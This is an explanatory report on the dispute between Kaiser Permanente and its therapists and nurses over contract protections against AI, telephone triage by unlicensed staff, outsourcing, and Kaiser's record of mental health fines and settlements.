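# The dispute over artificial intelligence between Kaiser Permanente and its health workers

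## Kaiser, its unions and its record in mental health care

In February 2026 workers at Kaiser Permanente, the largest private employer in California, were demanding contract protections against artificial intelligence (AI), which they warned could take jobs and harm patients. Therapists in Northern California were among them, and wanted Kaiser to pledge that it would use AI only to assist them and not to replace them. Kaiser denied that it planned to replace them. "AI does not replace human assessment and care," its spokesperson Candice Lee wrote, according to GovTech's *Unions Urge Guardrails as AI Expands in Mental Health and Medical Care*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times story. The dispute is partly about AI, but it also continues a much older one about whether Kaiser gives its mental health patients enough care, soon enough.

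### Insurer and provider in one

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes Kaiser as an organization that both insures and treats its members. Most American health insurers instead pay doctors and hospitals they do not run. Kaiser's premiums go to its insurance arm, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan. In California, members get care mainly through two medical groups, The Permanente Medical Group in the north and the Southern California Permanente Medical Group in the south.

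The division between Kaiser's health plan and its medical groups has caused problems. In the US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which closed several federal investigations of its mental health care, Kaiser acknowledged that the groups' roles had been unclear and that it had "not always intervened when necessary." It also accepted a continuing duty to oversee them. So although Kaiser usually responds to questions about AI by saying that care teams make the decisions, the insurer is still responsible for how those teams decide.

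A Kaiser member who cannot get an appointment has few other places to go. In KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente Back in the Hot Seat Over Mental Health Care*, Mark Peterson, a professor of public affairs at UCLA, described what happens with ordinary insurance when a therapist outside the network charges $300 an hour. The insurer recognizes $150 of that and pays half, so the patient gets back only a quarter of the bill. Kaiser members generally get nothing back, because Kaiser is a closed system. Kaiser does send some patients to outside therapists under contract, and its medical groups can refer patients out of the network, but Kaiser and the groups make those decisions. In 2024 a student in Chino told the Los Angeles Times, for *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare*, that her sessions with one of those contractors would soon stop, although her therapist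 thought she should continue. She could not afford to pay for them herself.

Changing insurer is not easy either, since millions of Californians have Kaiser through an employer. KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that San Francisco's public employers alone paid Kaiser $508 million in a year to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees. Whoever first decides what kind of care a member needs, and how urgently, therefore has considerable power over that member. This decision is called triage, and much of the disputed software relates to it.

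Kaiser had 12.8 million members and 225,461 employees at the end of September 2026, not counting about 25,000 physicians, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Fast facts*. Most are in California, where Kaiser has more than 9.6 million members, roughly a quarter of the state's population, and 183,742 employees, according to its *Our impact*. Most of those California employees belong to unions, though Kaiser publishes two different counts of its union members in the state, 150,400 and 130,500.

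### Who represents whom

The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) represents more than 4,700 therapists at Kaiser in California. In this dispute, "therapists" includes psychologists, social workers, addiction counselors and other mental health staff. About half are in the north and half in the south, and the two groups bargain separately. The southern therapists went on strike in October 2024 and signed a contract in May 2025. The northern contract expired on September 30, 2025. Kaiser Permanente's *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), a July message to staff, reported that there had been 34 bargaining sessions, that progress was "at a standstill" and that both sides were willing to try mediation. They still had no agreement at the end of that month.

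Kaiser's nurses belong to more than one union. The California Nurses Association (CNA) represents registered nurses in Northern California and at Kaiser's Los Angeles Medical Center. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (2026), CNA's talks for the northern nurses opened on July 7, 2026. Vinasco's *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (2026) reported that CNA members picketed over staffing and AI on September 1. They did not stop work.

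Other nurses belong to the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals (UNAC/UHCP), which also represents pharmacists and physician assistants and has about 31,000 members at Kaiser in California and Hawaii. UNAC/UHCP is part of the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a coalition that represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees and has worked with management in a formal partnership since 1997. UNAC/UHCP's contracts expired on the same day as the northern therapists', Pasadena Now reported. Its members struck for four weeks early in 2026 and in March ratified a new contract that runs to September 2029, according to Local News Matters. By mid-April Alliance unions had ratified 52 agreements covering more than 61,000 people, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). Kaiser workers therefore had no single contract or common position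 on AI.

### Bargaining, expiry and the two sorts of strike

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates one contract for everyone in a defined group of employees. The contract covers pay, schedules, workloads, layoffs and anything else the two sides agree to include. American law requires both sides to bargain in good faith, but not to reach an agreement.

A contract lasts a fixed number of years and usually bars strikes while it is in force, so a union gains leverage when the contract expires. Most of the old terms stay in place while talks continue, and the employer generally may not change working conditions on its own until the talks reach a real deadlock. Wages also stay the same, which puts pressure on the workers. Kaiser told the northern therapists in July 2026 that the raises on offer would start only after ratification and would not be backdated to the day the contract ended.

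An employer may hire permanent replacements for workers who strike for better terms, but not for workers who strike over its breach of labor law. The latter is called an unfair labor practice strike, and the strikers can have their jobs back when they offer to return, so unions have reason to prefer that label. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) used it for the strike its northern therapists authorized in February 2026, alleging in the press release *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026) that Kaiser had overhauled its triage of mental health patients without bargaining over the change. UNAC/UHCP used it for its January strike, alleging that Kaiser had refused to bargain in good faith, as Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026) reported. Such charges are only allegations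 until the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears them, upholds them.

### Fines, settlements and the strike of 2022

The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates health plans, fined Kaiser $4 million for failing to cut waiting times, giving patients inaccurate information and keeping poor track of appointments. It was the department's first heavy fine against Kaiser over mental health. KFF Health News dates it to 2013, and CalMatters, in a story republished as Abridged's *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), to 2014.

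In 2022 the northern therapists struck for ten weeks over workloads and waiting times. Jacobin's *Mental Health Workers Fight for AI Protections in California* (2026) calls this the longest strike by mental health workers on record, but that is out of date, because the southern therapists' strike was already in its fourth month when KFF Health News wrote about it. The northern therapists won more time for work outside therapy sessions and measures to get patients a prompt follow-up appointment after intake, according to People's World's *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026), a sympathetic account in a left-wing labor paper. NUHW cites a state investigation that found Kaiser had cancelled 11,803 therapy appointments during the northern strike.

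Those gains bear on the AI dispute because the therapists won time for answering messages and writing up notes, and note-taking software is meant to shorten that same work. NUHW says that Kaiser now wants to take back the scheduling rules. Therapists who hear both proposals in the same negotiations have some reason to connect them, whatever Kaiser intends.

In October 2023, Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine, the largest in the DMHC's history, and to invest another $150 million over five years in mental health care. The DMHC had examined Kaiser's mental health services after a jump in complaints and found late appointments, weak oversight of the medical groups and poor handling of grievances. Kaiser conceded in the settlement that it "lacks sufficient behavioral health providers." Another finding is relevant to the events of 2026. State law requires a health plan to follow professional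 guidelines when it decides on mental health treatment, but the DMHC could not find evidence of their use in patients' records, which instead contained scores from questionnaires that patients had filled in about themselves.

On February 10, 2026, the US Department of Labor announced a settlement over similar allegations that Kaiser had kept too few mental health providers in its network and had used patients' questionnaire answers to improperly keep them from care. Kaiser must pay at least $28,323,219 to members who had bought treatment elsewhere, plus a penalty of $2,832,321. Kaiser had combined patients' answers about well-being, depression, anxiety and functioning into a score called the "behavioral health index." It acknowledged that its monitoring had been too weak for at least part of the period, so providers "may have been permitted" to rely on the index in setting the level of care.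 Kaiser may no longer let providers use the index alone to decide how much therapy a patient gets or for how long, and it must report to the department every quarter for two years.

This is narrower than an admission that patients were turned away because of a score. Kaiser told the Los Angeles Times in 2024 that such self-assessments are never the only factor. Still, two regulators had separately objected to the use of questionnaire scores to do a clinician's job, and neither case depended on calling the scores AI.

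NUHW combines the two settlements and says Kaiser has faced more than $230 million in "penalties" since 2023. The total is correct, but "penalties" is too strong a word, because only about $53 million of it is fines. Another $150 million is investment in care, and the rest goes back to members. A comparison by KFF Health News is more informative. It found that before the federal case, Kaiser accounted for over $54 million of the $55.7 million in mental health fines that the DMHC had levied on all insurers in two decades. However, one case makes up most of that total, and the department has found dozens of violations at nine other plans.

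Kaiser blames a shortage of clinicians and a surge in demand during the pandemic, and says it has spent over $1.1 billion on mental health services since 2020. In a message to staff two days before the therapists' March strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said its number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California had grown 25% over five years. In early 2025 it reported average waits of 48 hours for urgent appointments and six business days for others, within the state's ten-day limit. The therapists complain mostly about waits for follow-up appointments, which can be long even when the average wait for a first appointment is short.

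### What the dispute calls "AI"

The word covers three quite different sorts of program here, and they go wrong in different ways.

The simplest is a fixed scoring rule. Someone decides in advance how many points each answer earns and what happens at each total, so the same answers always produce the same result. The program does not learn from data. The behavioral health index fits this description. So does scripted telephone triage as the therapists describe it, with unlicensed staff reading out questions, although NUHW also alleges that AI helps choose the next step. The E-Visit, Kaiser's online questionnaire for members who report symptoms, also appears to use a fixed scoring rule, though Kaiser has not confirmed this. KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist's Job?* describes a series of questions, a score and a recommendation about where to go next. Kaiser spokesperson Lena Howland told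 CalMatters that the tool does not use AI to diagnose, to make clinical decisions or to determine medical necessity (the test for whether a plan must cover a treatment), but gave no further details of the technology. Her statement does not rule out AI for other purposes. A scoring rule depends on accurate answers, and Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist on NUHW's bargaining committee, points out that people with depression commonly play down their symptoms.

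A predictive model, by contrast, gets its rule from past cases. Developers give it records of earlier patients and their outcomes, and the program adjusts itself until it can estimate the chance of the same outcome for a new patient. GovTech reported that Kaiser uses this kind of AI to predict which hospital patients may get sicker. Such a model will raise some false alarms and miss some real declines, and its practical value depends on how many of each. This kind of AI has played only a small part in the therapists' case.

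Some Kaiser doctors and therapists use Abridge, a generative AI program that records and transcribes a visit and drafts the clinical note. A draft can leave out something the patient said or include something nobody said. Kaiser says its clinicians check each note for accuracy. Kaiser also offers its members at least one mental health app with an AI chatbot. The term "chatbot" doesn't show whether the program generates its replies or picks them from a prewritten list. KQED found no Kaiser chatbot that acts as a therapist.

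It is harder to tell whether the software that monitors nurses' telephone calls is AI. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) reports complaints about workplace surveillance tools and AI together. Software needs only a clock and a rule to time a call, but it would need some kind of model to judge what a nurse said.

California requires a licensed professional to make medical decisions and, in the wording that NUHW relies on, bars "artificial intelligence, algorithms, or other software tools" from supplanting the professional's judgment. The union could therefore have a case even if the E-Visit only does arithmetic and Kaiser is right that it is not AI.

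## What the therapists demanded in February 2026 and what Kaiser offered

In February 2026, the northern therapists wanted Kaiser to pledge that AI would assist workers and not replace them. Their southern colleagues already had a similar pledge in their contract. Kaiser instead offered to negotiate over the effects of new AI tools as they arrived. "We don't know what the future holds," its spokesperson Candice Lee wrote, according to GovTech. She said Kaiser's proposal would commit it to bargain if new AI technologies changed working conditions.

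Ilana Marcucci-Morris of the union's bargaining team thought Kaiser was planning to "reduce their need for human workers and human clinicians." Kaiser says AI will spare its staff tedious work such as note-taking, but she saw that as a first step toward needing fewer of them. She accepted that technology can be useful but said AI's mistakes had had "grave" consequences for patients, though GovTech's story gives no example of such a mistake.

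Matt Hannan, a psychologist on the same bargaining team, told a rally that Kaiser "won't give us language protecting our jobs from AI," as People's World reported. Natalie Rogers, a psychiatric provider at Kaiser, said in Claycord's *Kaiser Mental Health Care Workers Stage 1 Day Strike* (2026) that she wanted AI as a tool, "but not to replace some of the functions that we do." A promise to protect jobs would still let Kaiser give part of a therapist's work to software as long as it kept the therapist, but a promise to protect functions would not. The union's public statements sometimes make one demand and sometimes the other.

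### The clause in the southern contract

The southern therapists got their AI clause after a strike that began on October 21, 2024 and lasted more than six months. Some Kaiser mental health workers also held a hunger strike in Los Angeles in 2025. They demanded better services and patient care, according to GovTech, which does not mention AI among their aims. Kaiser Permanente (2025) told the chair of the state Assembly's health committee on May 6 that the two sides had a tentative agreement and that the union had ended its "open-ended strike."

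The resulting contract, NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026), runs to September 2028. Its Article 29 covers new technology, which it defines to include AI. Under the article, the purpose of using new technology "is not intended to replace, but to assist bargaining unit employees," meaning the workers whom the contract covers. NUHW's fact sheet on the northern talks (2026) quotes this as "is not to replace but to assist," omitting "intended."

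Either way, the sentence states a purpose, which is weaker than a guarantee. Kaiser could install a program to save therapists time, find a year later that it needed fewer therapists, and truthfully say that it had never meant to replace anyone.

Under the rest of the article, new technology "should support clinical decision making" and let therapists focus on work that includes "the individualized assessment and care of each patient." It must not put anyone's license at risk. Kaiser must notify the union before it introduces or modifies technology in ways that materially affect therapists' working conditions and practice. If the union asks, Kaiser must also involve a regional steering committee on professional practice to make sure the technology is used in keeping with these principles. The article does not mention layoffs, and it gives the union no veto.

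### Offers and counteroffers in the north

The expired northern contract, NUHW's *Integrated Behavioral Health Services Collective Bargaining Agreement*, lists no article or side letter on technology in its table of contents, so NUHW was seeking a new protection. Some coverage of the March strike suggested that the protection already existed. Claycord, for instance, reported union officials as saying that Kaiser was trying to "eliminate" language about technology not replacing workers.

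The full text of the northern technology proposals does not appear to be public, but both sides have described them. NUHW wanted the southern wording. Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining sessions provide robust exchanges* (2025) summarizes Kaiser's first counterproposal as a commitment to "communicating and discussing" new technology that materially affects therapists or the way they practice. In November, Kaiser Permanente (2025) told staff it was standing by a proposed side letter indicating that new technology "is intended to support clinicians in their work." This wording resembles the southern clause without "not replace."

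Lee's February offer to bargain went further than a promise to discuss, because bargaining carries a duty of good faith. But her offer covered changes in working conditions, not whether to adopt a tool at all. Employers generally have to bargain with their unions over such changes anyway, unless the contract waives that duty.

After the March strike, NUHW made another proposal on technology. In *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), Kaiser Permanente said it was considering the proposal but rejected "restrictive contract language" in general. Kaiser argued that it had to be able to adapt as laws, regulations and technology change.

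In June Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced that it had proposed an AI committee of managers, therapists and union representatives, who would give "input and recommendations" on AI in mental health care. It compared the committee with those it had negotiated with its partnership unions, and complained that NUHW had rejected the idea without discussing its substance. The offer was still open in August, according to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026).

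NUHW called the committee "powerless" because Kaiser could veto the union's appointments and ignore the committee's recommendations. If that description is right, the union would have less say than it had on the professional practice committees in the expired contract. Those committees could also only make recommendations, but the union chose its own members. NUHW may also have disliked the model Kaiser had in mind, the Alliance's AI agreement, which lists "accelerated" implementation of AI among its expected outcomes (UNAC/UHCP, 2026).

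### An example: software that does a third of the intake

Suppose a clinic has 30 therapists who each spend six hours a week on intake, the first assessment of a new patient. Kaiser introduces software that does a third of this work, saving each therapist two hours a week and the clinic 60. In the expired contract's example, a full-time therapist has about 30 hours a week for patients, so the software frees the equivalent of two full-time posts. Kaiser could use the time for more therapy, leave the next two vacancies unfilled, or lay off two people.

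| Clause or offer | Could Kaiser introduce the software? | What would it have to do? | Could it then cut the two posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern contract, 2025 | Yes, if the purpose is to assist therapists | Notify the union first, and involve the steering committee if asked | Perhaps; the union would have to show that Kaiser's purpose was replacement |
| Northern therapists' demand, as GovTech reported it | Yes, if it only assists therapists | Unclear | No, on a plain reading |
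| Kaiser's offer of September 2025 | Yes | Communicate and discuss | Yes, under the ordinary layoff rules |
| Kaiser's offer of February 2026 | Yes | Bargain over changed working conditions | Yes, once it had met its duty to bargain |
| Kaiser's committee proposal of June 2026 | Yes | Hear the committee's recommendations | Yes; the committee could only advise |

None of these would clearly keep the software out. A therapist under the southern contract could object that the software had taken over individualized assessment. Kaiser would presumably answer that a therapist still completes every assessment, and the contract doesn't settle who would be right.

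It is odd that Kaiser will not accept the southern clause in the north, given how mild it is. According to NUHW, Kaiser said it needed "flexibility" when therapists asked whether AI might replace their jobs. Yet in March Kaiser told the same therapists that AI "cannot replace mental health clinicians." If that is so, a promise not to replace them should constrain Kaiser little. Kaiser could reasonably reply that a broad promise invites grievances over ordinary software that nobody meant as a replacement. But it accepted that risk in the south, and it did not explain in its April message why the north should be different.

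### The "Terrible Three"

By summer 2026 the union was campaigning against what it called the "Terrible Three": Kaiser's stance on AI, its proposal on outsourcing and layoffs, and its demand for control over how it provides care. NUHW's *San Francisco Supervisors to Hold Special Hearing on Kaiser Contract Demands* dates all three positions to the summer of 2025.

Kaiser's April message also listed "3 key proposals," but the two lists share only control over the model of care. Kaiser's other two proposals were to end the fixed ratio of new to returning patients and to redefine the time therapists get for work outside appointments. Kaiser says it would keep that time at 20% but stop counting training and department meetings toward it, which it called closing a "loophole." The expired contract's worked examples already subtract meetings before calculating the 20%, so it is unclear what the loophole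 was.

The ratio helped protect jobs. Under the expired contract, Kaiser had to schedule five return appointments for every new patient. If it failed to do so for more than a month, it had to send patients to therapists outside the union, with the promise that such referrals "will not result in the elimination of bargaining unit positions." If the problem lasted more than three months, Kaiser generally had to adjust its staffing. Removing the ratio would therefore remove a trigger for hiring, and the promise about jobs would no longer apply to anything.

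In its place, according to NUHW, Kaiser wants wording under which outside referrals may "result in the elimination" of therapists' jobs, with severance terms for those it lays off. The southern contract has a similar passage, which provides for 60 days' notice, preference and training for other open jobs, and three months' pay and benefits for those who sign a separation agreement. That contract also lets Kaiser refer patients outside if it judges that this would improve access or meet members' expectations. This is broader than the general rule in the expired northern contract, which allowed outside referrals when Kaiser could not offer an appointment within the legal time limit.

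Kaiser defends the proposals by arguing that demand for therapy is growing faster than the supply of therapists. When it presented them in August 2025, Kaiser Permanente (2025) said that the ratio had been useful while it was struggling to meet a 2022 law requiring follow-up appointments within 10 days. It said that it now exceeded the requirements "thanks to an expanded care network" and that the ratio had begun to cause delays. Two days later, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations focus on patient access, therapist support* (2025), it was discussing new layoff language with the union, while saying that it also needed more in-person capacity from its own therapists. By March 2026, Kaiser Permanente (2026) wanted to use its outside network "without constraint."

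The dispute over clinical decisions is about Kaiser's demand for "sole discretion" to set or change how it organizes and delivers mental health care. NUHW's fact sheet says Kaiser is demanding this "for the first time." That can only be true of the north, since NUHW's own southern contract already gives Kaiser the same power. The northern therapists would lose a side letter under which a group of them works with management to improve the model of care. That group can advise management but not overrule it, so NUHW exaggerates when it says that Kaiser would "deprive clinicians of any voice" they now have. In the south, Kaiser has to meet once a year with up to eight employees chosen by the union to hear their views.

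A model of care covers things like how patients enter the system and what kinds of treatment are offered. Control over the model could weaken Kaiser's offer on AI. In the intake example, Kaiser might argue that the software was part of its operating model, so it could introduce the software at its sole discretion, without bargaining. Control over the model would not by itself let a manager overrule a therapist about a particular patient, and state law would still require a licensed professional's judgment.

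*SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI*, from the local radio station KALW, gives a different version of the list. Its three demands concern outsourcing, the exclusion of therapists from clinical decisions, and more referrals to "AI-based therapy platforms." NUHW's own list doesn't include those referrals, although its fact sheet warns that Kaiser would "push patients onto AI-based protocols." None of the contract wording that NUHW quotes mentions AI therapy. When Kaiser writes about its external network, it means human therapists, and it told KALW that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians." Broad discretion over the model of care might allow such referrals in future, but that is an inference from the contract wording, and Kaiser has not proposed it.

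In the north, NUHW wants the southern contract's technology clause and Kaiser wants its terms on outsourcing and the model of care, but neither wants the part the other is seeking. The northern therapists would give up protections they won by striking in 2022 if the two sides compromised by adopting both, as in the south. Four days of mediation in August brought no progress, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution Opposing* (2026).

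### Are therapists losing their jobs?

Kaiser's best evidence against the fear of job loss is its hiring. Kaiser said in its March message that it had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years and had "never had a reduction in force of mental health clinicians in Northern California." It also says it trains more than 400 people a year. These are Kaiser's own figures, but a mass layoff of therapists would be hard to hide, and NUHW does not dispute the figures in its fact sheet.

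Growth appears to have slowed. If the doubling refers to the same group as the 25% rise in Northern California over the past five years, the number must have grown 60% in the five years before that, and annual growth would have fallen from about 10% to under 5%. A shortage of therapists could explain the slowdown even if AI played no part, and the two figures may not cover the same people. Still, a ten-year total is poor evidence of what Kaiser will do with tools it has only recently adopted.

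Jobs can also disappear without layoffs. Licensed therapists used to handle telephone triage in Northern California, but in January 2024 Kaiser began a new system that relies on unlicensed staff, according to a complaint to the state regulator by NUHW (2025). *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) also reports a decline in triage staffing. If Kaiser laid nobody off, these therapists must have moved to other duties or left. The expired contract let Kaiser make the final decision on changes in duties. NUHW says that Kaiser is "already using AI to replace therapist jobs", and Kaiser says that it has never laid off a therapist in the region. Both could be partly right, because the triage posts disappeared but the therapists in them could have stayed on in other roles. Even then, much of the work passed to lower-paid people using a script, and not simply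 to a machine.

Attrition is harder to see, because an employer that doesn't replace people who retire or resign can shrink a department without giving notice to anyone. Kaiser's growing headcount is evidence that this has not happened on a large scale so far, but the total could hide cuts in particular roles. Becker's Hospital Review's *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections* quotes a Kaiser spokesperson as saying that "AI automates tasks, not jobs." Automating tasks can still reduce the number of workers needed. In the intake example, no therapist loses more than two hours' work a week, but the clinic could manage with two fewer therapists.

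Outsourcing looks like the more immediate threat. Kaiser already uses contractors such as Rula Health, a network of therapists who treat its members by video (Medical Xpress, 2024). Kaiser credits its expanded network with improving follow-up care. According to KQED, Kaiser says it has invested more than $2 billion since 2020 in its mental health facilities and provider networks. If demand grows fast enough, Kaiser can hire more therapists and still send a rising share of patients elsewhere. Neither Kaiser's bargaining messages nor NUHW's fact sheet gives the share of appointments that outside therapists provide each year.

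According to NUHW, Kaiser's proposed layoff terms cover jobs that it eliminates because of outside providers, and have no stated connection with AI. A ban on replacing therapists with AI would not stop Kaiser from replacing them with contractors.

Kaiser's shortage argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will cause layoffs soon. An organization that cannot find enough therapists has little reason to lay any off, and regulators are watching how quickly Kaiser's patients get care. In the intake example, Kaiser would most likely use the 60 hours for appointments. But triage determines how many patients reach a therapist. If software or a script sent more of them to classes, apps or self-help, Kaiser would need fewer therapists even if just as many people asked for help.

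Broader research on AI and employment offers more evidence about clerical workers than about therapists. GovTech cites a January 2026 study by two research organizations, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to GovTech, the study considered both how much AI is improving at an occupation's tasks and whether workers have the skills and support to move to other jobs. Medical administrative assistants were among the most exposed to AI and were also less likely to be able to move. Other vulnerable groups included office clerks, insurance sales agents and translators.

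Exposure here means that AI can do, or may soon do, much of the work. It does not predict layoffs, because employers may respond by cutting staff or by getting more done. GovTech does not name therapists among the vulnerable occupations. Medical administrative assistants do office work, which is closer to the work of Kaiser's call center staff than to therapy. If the study is a guide, further automation may threaten the unlicensed employees who took over telephone triage more than the therapists who used to do it.

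There is little direct evidence of how AI is affecting therapists' jobs in 2026. It could reduce them if patients chose chatbots instead. GovTech reports that a survey by the polling firm Ipsos and the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an advocacy group, found that about 1% of American adults were already using AI chatbots for mental health care in November 2025, and roughly 12% said they were likely to in the next six months. Some of them may want a chatbot alongside a therapist, or may never have been able to afford a therapist.

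## Telephone triage by unlicensed staff

NUHW has told the DMHC that Kaiser's new telephone triage system, in which unlicensed staff handle most of the calls therapists used to take, is illegal and dangerous. The union's legal argument is much stronger than its evidence of harm.

### The old calls

Most public information about either system comes from the union. NUHW (2025) described the old system in a complaint to the DMHC dated July 17, 2025. Many clinics had teams of "triage clinicians," therapists Kaiser had hired for this job. In smaller areas, therapists who took the calls also covered emergency rooms. New triage clinicians spent four weeks observing an experienced colleague, who then observed them. They generally needed about a year to become fully competent.

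A call usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a brief history, assessed the caller's risk of harming themselves or others, and made a preliminary diagnosis. Callers in crisis went to the emergency room. Those at risk but not in crisis got an urgent appointment within 48 hours, and the rest got a routine one within 10 business days. The clinician also told callers what to expect next and could refer them to the addiction department or an outside therapist.

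Clinicians could also depart from their questions and ask more if they noticed a flat voice or odd speech. A trained therapist would ask whether a teenager had stopped washing or had lost friends, which parents might not think to mention.

Therapists were once more critical of Kaiser's telephone assessments. *Despite Quick Fixes, Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Care Still Lags*, a KFF Health News article, reported that after an earlier settlement with the DMHC in 2017, therapists said Kaiser relied on "perfunctory intake interviews" by phone to look better on the state's measures. Intake is not the same as triage, but the complaint is similar to those about triage.

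### A script and a three-minute call

Since January 2024, calls have gone through a "One Mental Health" line to a call center whose telephone service representatives work from home. According to NUHW, the job requires only a high school diploma. At first the representatives took calls only from new patients, but in February 2025 Kaiser began sending them calls from returning patients too.

The representative reads out one to four questions, depending on the caller's responses, and enters the answers in the patient's medical record. The call typically takes less than three minutes. The first question for adults is whether they have had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else "currently or in the last 5 days." Callers who say anxiety or depression is a concern get further questions about the past two weeks from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire on depression symptoms. One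 version of the script also asks about voices telling the caller to hurt someone. Parents calling about a child answer questions about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and harm to others in the last two weeks, and about abuse in the last 30 days.

The representative then sends the caller down one of several routes.

| Route | Which callers take it, according to NUHW |
|---|---|
| Immediate transfer to a Regional Triage Center, where licensed therapists work | Those who report thoughts of harming themselves or others |
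| Urgent appointment within 48 hours | Since April 2025, those who seem at risk but not in immediate crisis |
| Intake appointment with a Kaiser therapist within 10 business days | Those with no sign of urgency |
| Kaiser's addiction department | Those who need addiction treatment, if the representative recognizes it |
| Outside vendors: AbleTo, Grow Therapy, Two Chairs, and Little Otter for children | Those with "mild to moderate" symptoms |
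| ADAPT, Kaiser's own short, structured course of therapy | Adults with "mild to moderate" symptoms |
| Health education classes | NUHW gives no criterion |

It is unclear how a representative concludes "mild to moderate" from so few answers. NUHW says that representatives make this judgment themselves and that no licensed clinician reviews or co-signs it. Some representatives can also book callers into a trial program for specific phobias.

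NUHW's criticism of the urgent route is debatable. A Kaiser manager in Oakland told staff that representatives could book an urgent appointment, which takes place within 48 hours, for patients who said they were feeling worse or who asked for one. NUHW objects that no clinician checks whether these patients will be safe while they wait. But patients who can see a therapist that soon just by asking are in some ways better off than those who must first persuade a triage clinician.

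In *COMPLAINT*, a press statement about the filing, NUHW says that the representatives "use an algorithm." The filed complaint describes a branching script but no software that scores the answers.

The press statement's claim that Kaiser "has stopped using licensed therapists" to assess callers is also overstated, since licensed therapists staff the Regional Triage Center and some local triage clinicians remain. Harimandir Khalsa, who works at Kaiser's Walnut Creek Medical Center, told Romeo that her team had shrunk from nine to three in just over three years.

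### The score used in Southern California

In the south, the change began in 2019 and does involve software. In a complaint dated April 8, 2025, NUHW (2025) says that clerks ask callers yes-or-no questions about symptoms, suicidal or homicidal thoughts and past treatment, in calls of under five minutes. The clerks type the answers into a program from Lucet, formerly called Tridiuum. The program calculates an acuity score, a measure of how serious the caller's condition appears to be, and shows the clerk what to offer. Kaiser, in a description the union reproduces, says the program "identifies acuity range of patient and prompts call center agent to book" with a suitable provider.

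NUHW does not give the points for each answer or the cut-offs. It says the program relies on the behavioral health index, the score at issue in the 2026 federal settlement.

The complaint includes 75 pages of Kaiser's training slides for clerks, from November 2024, which are better evidence than either side's summary. Kaiser trains clerks to screen psychiatry patients before booking them with its own therapists, so that the clerks can first offer outside therapists from Rula or Lucet, or ADAPT. In the south, ADAPT consists of about eight video sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. The screening score determines what clerks offer first. Patients may decline the screening, and those offered other care may ask to stay with a Kaiser therapist, if they know they can. The clerk then records the appointment they turned down.

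*Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks* reports Kaiser's statement that the screening tool does not use AI or large language models. Lucet said it uses neither generative AI nor large language models for clinical decisions. Both statements are plausible if the program is a fixed scoring rule. Lucet also said it was not a provider in Kaiser's external network, which is hard to reconcile with slides with instructions for clerks to offer patients "a RULA or LUCET provider."

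The most serious allegation in the April complaint is that the system "routinely" books suicidal patients into ADAPT. NUHW says these include patients who score 3 or higher on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which runs from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the person has thought of a method of suicide but has no plan or intention to act. This would be a serious failure because ADAPT is for mild to moderate conditions, but the union does not say how many such patients there were.

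### What an unlicensed employee may ask

Section 1367.03 of California's Health and Safety Code, as it appears in the California Legislature's *California 2021 SB225 Chaptered* (2021), requires health plans to offer telephone triage around the clock, with a wait of no more than 30 minutes. It defines triage as an assessment of symptoms by a physician, a registered nurse or another qualified health professional to determine how urgently someone needs care.

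An unlicensed employee may ask a caller questions on behalf of licensed staff so that the caller can be referred to them. But the employee may not, "under any circumstances," use the answers to assess or advise the caller, make a decision about the caller's condition, or determine when the caller needs to see a licensed professional.

If a caller says yes to the question about self-harm, the law allows the representative to transfer the call immediately to a licensed therapist. If the caller says no and gets an appointment nine days later, that answer has helped determine the wait without a licensed person hearing it, which looks very much like what the law forbids. Sending someone to an outside vendor because their symptoms sound mild is even harder to defend, because it involves a judgment about their condition.

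Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Campini Chambers told Anderson that the allegations in the April complaint were "simply false." She said that clerks only schedule appointments, that clinicians do all assessments and decide on treatment, and that clerks know to involve clinical staff when a caller needs immediate care. Kaiser repeated the last point in July 2026, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. But Campini Chambers also said that clerks use the screening questions to direct patients to "the most suitable and efficient type of appointment," which seems to require using the answers.

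Kaiser's best defense may be that the clerk follows a fixed rule and makes no decision. NUHW argues in the April complaint that the algorithm must then be making the decision, and that an algorithm is not a health professional either. Romeo reported that Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, agrees with the union that a licensed professional must decide what level of care a patient needs.

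Health Plan of San Joaquin, another California insurer, takes a similarly strict view of a parallel rule for Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for people on low incomes. Its *Provider Education* tells providers that even a licensed vocational nurse may collect information but not interpret it to set a patient's priority for treatment.

NUHW also says that representatives introduce themselves as a "Mental Health Representative" and that callers who mistake them for therapists start recounting abuse and other trauma. A separate provision in the California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023) bars staff of telephone medical advice services from using titles that would make a reasonable person think they are licensed. The provision may not cover Kaiser's call center, and "representative" is hardly a clinical title.

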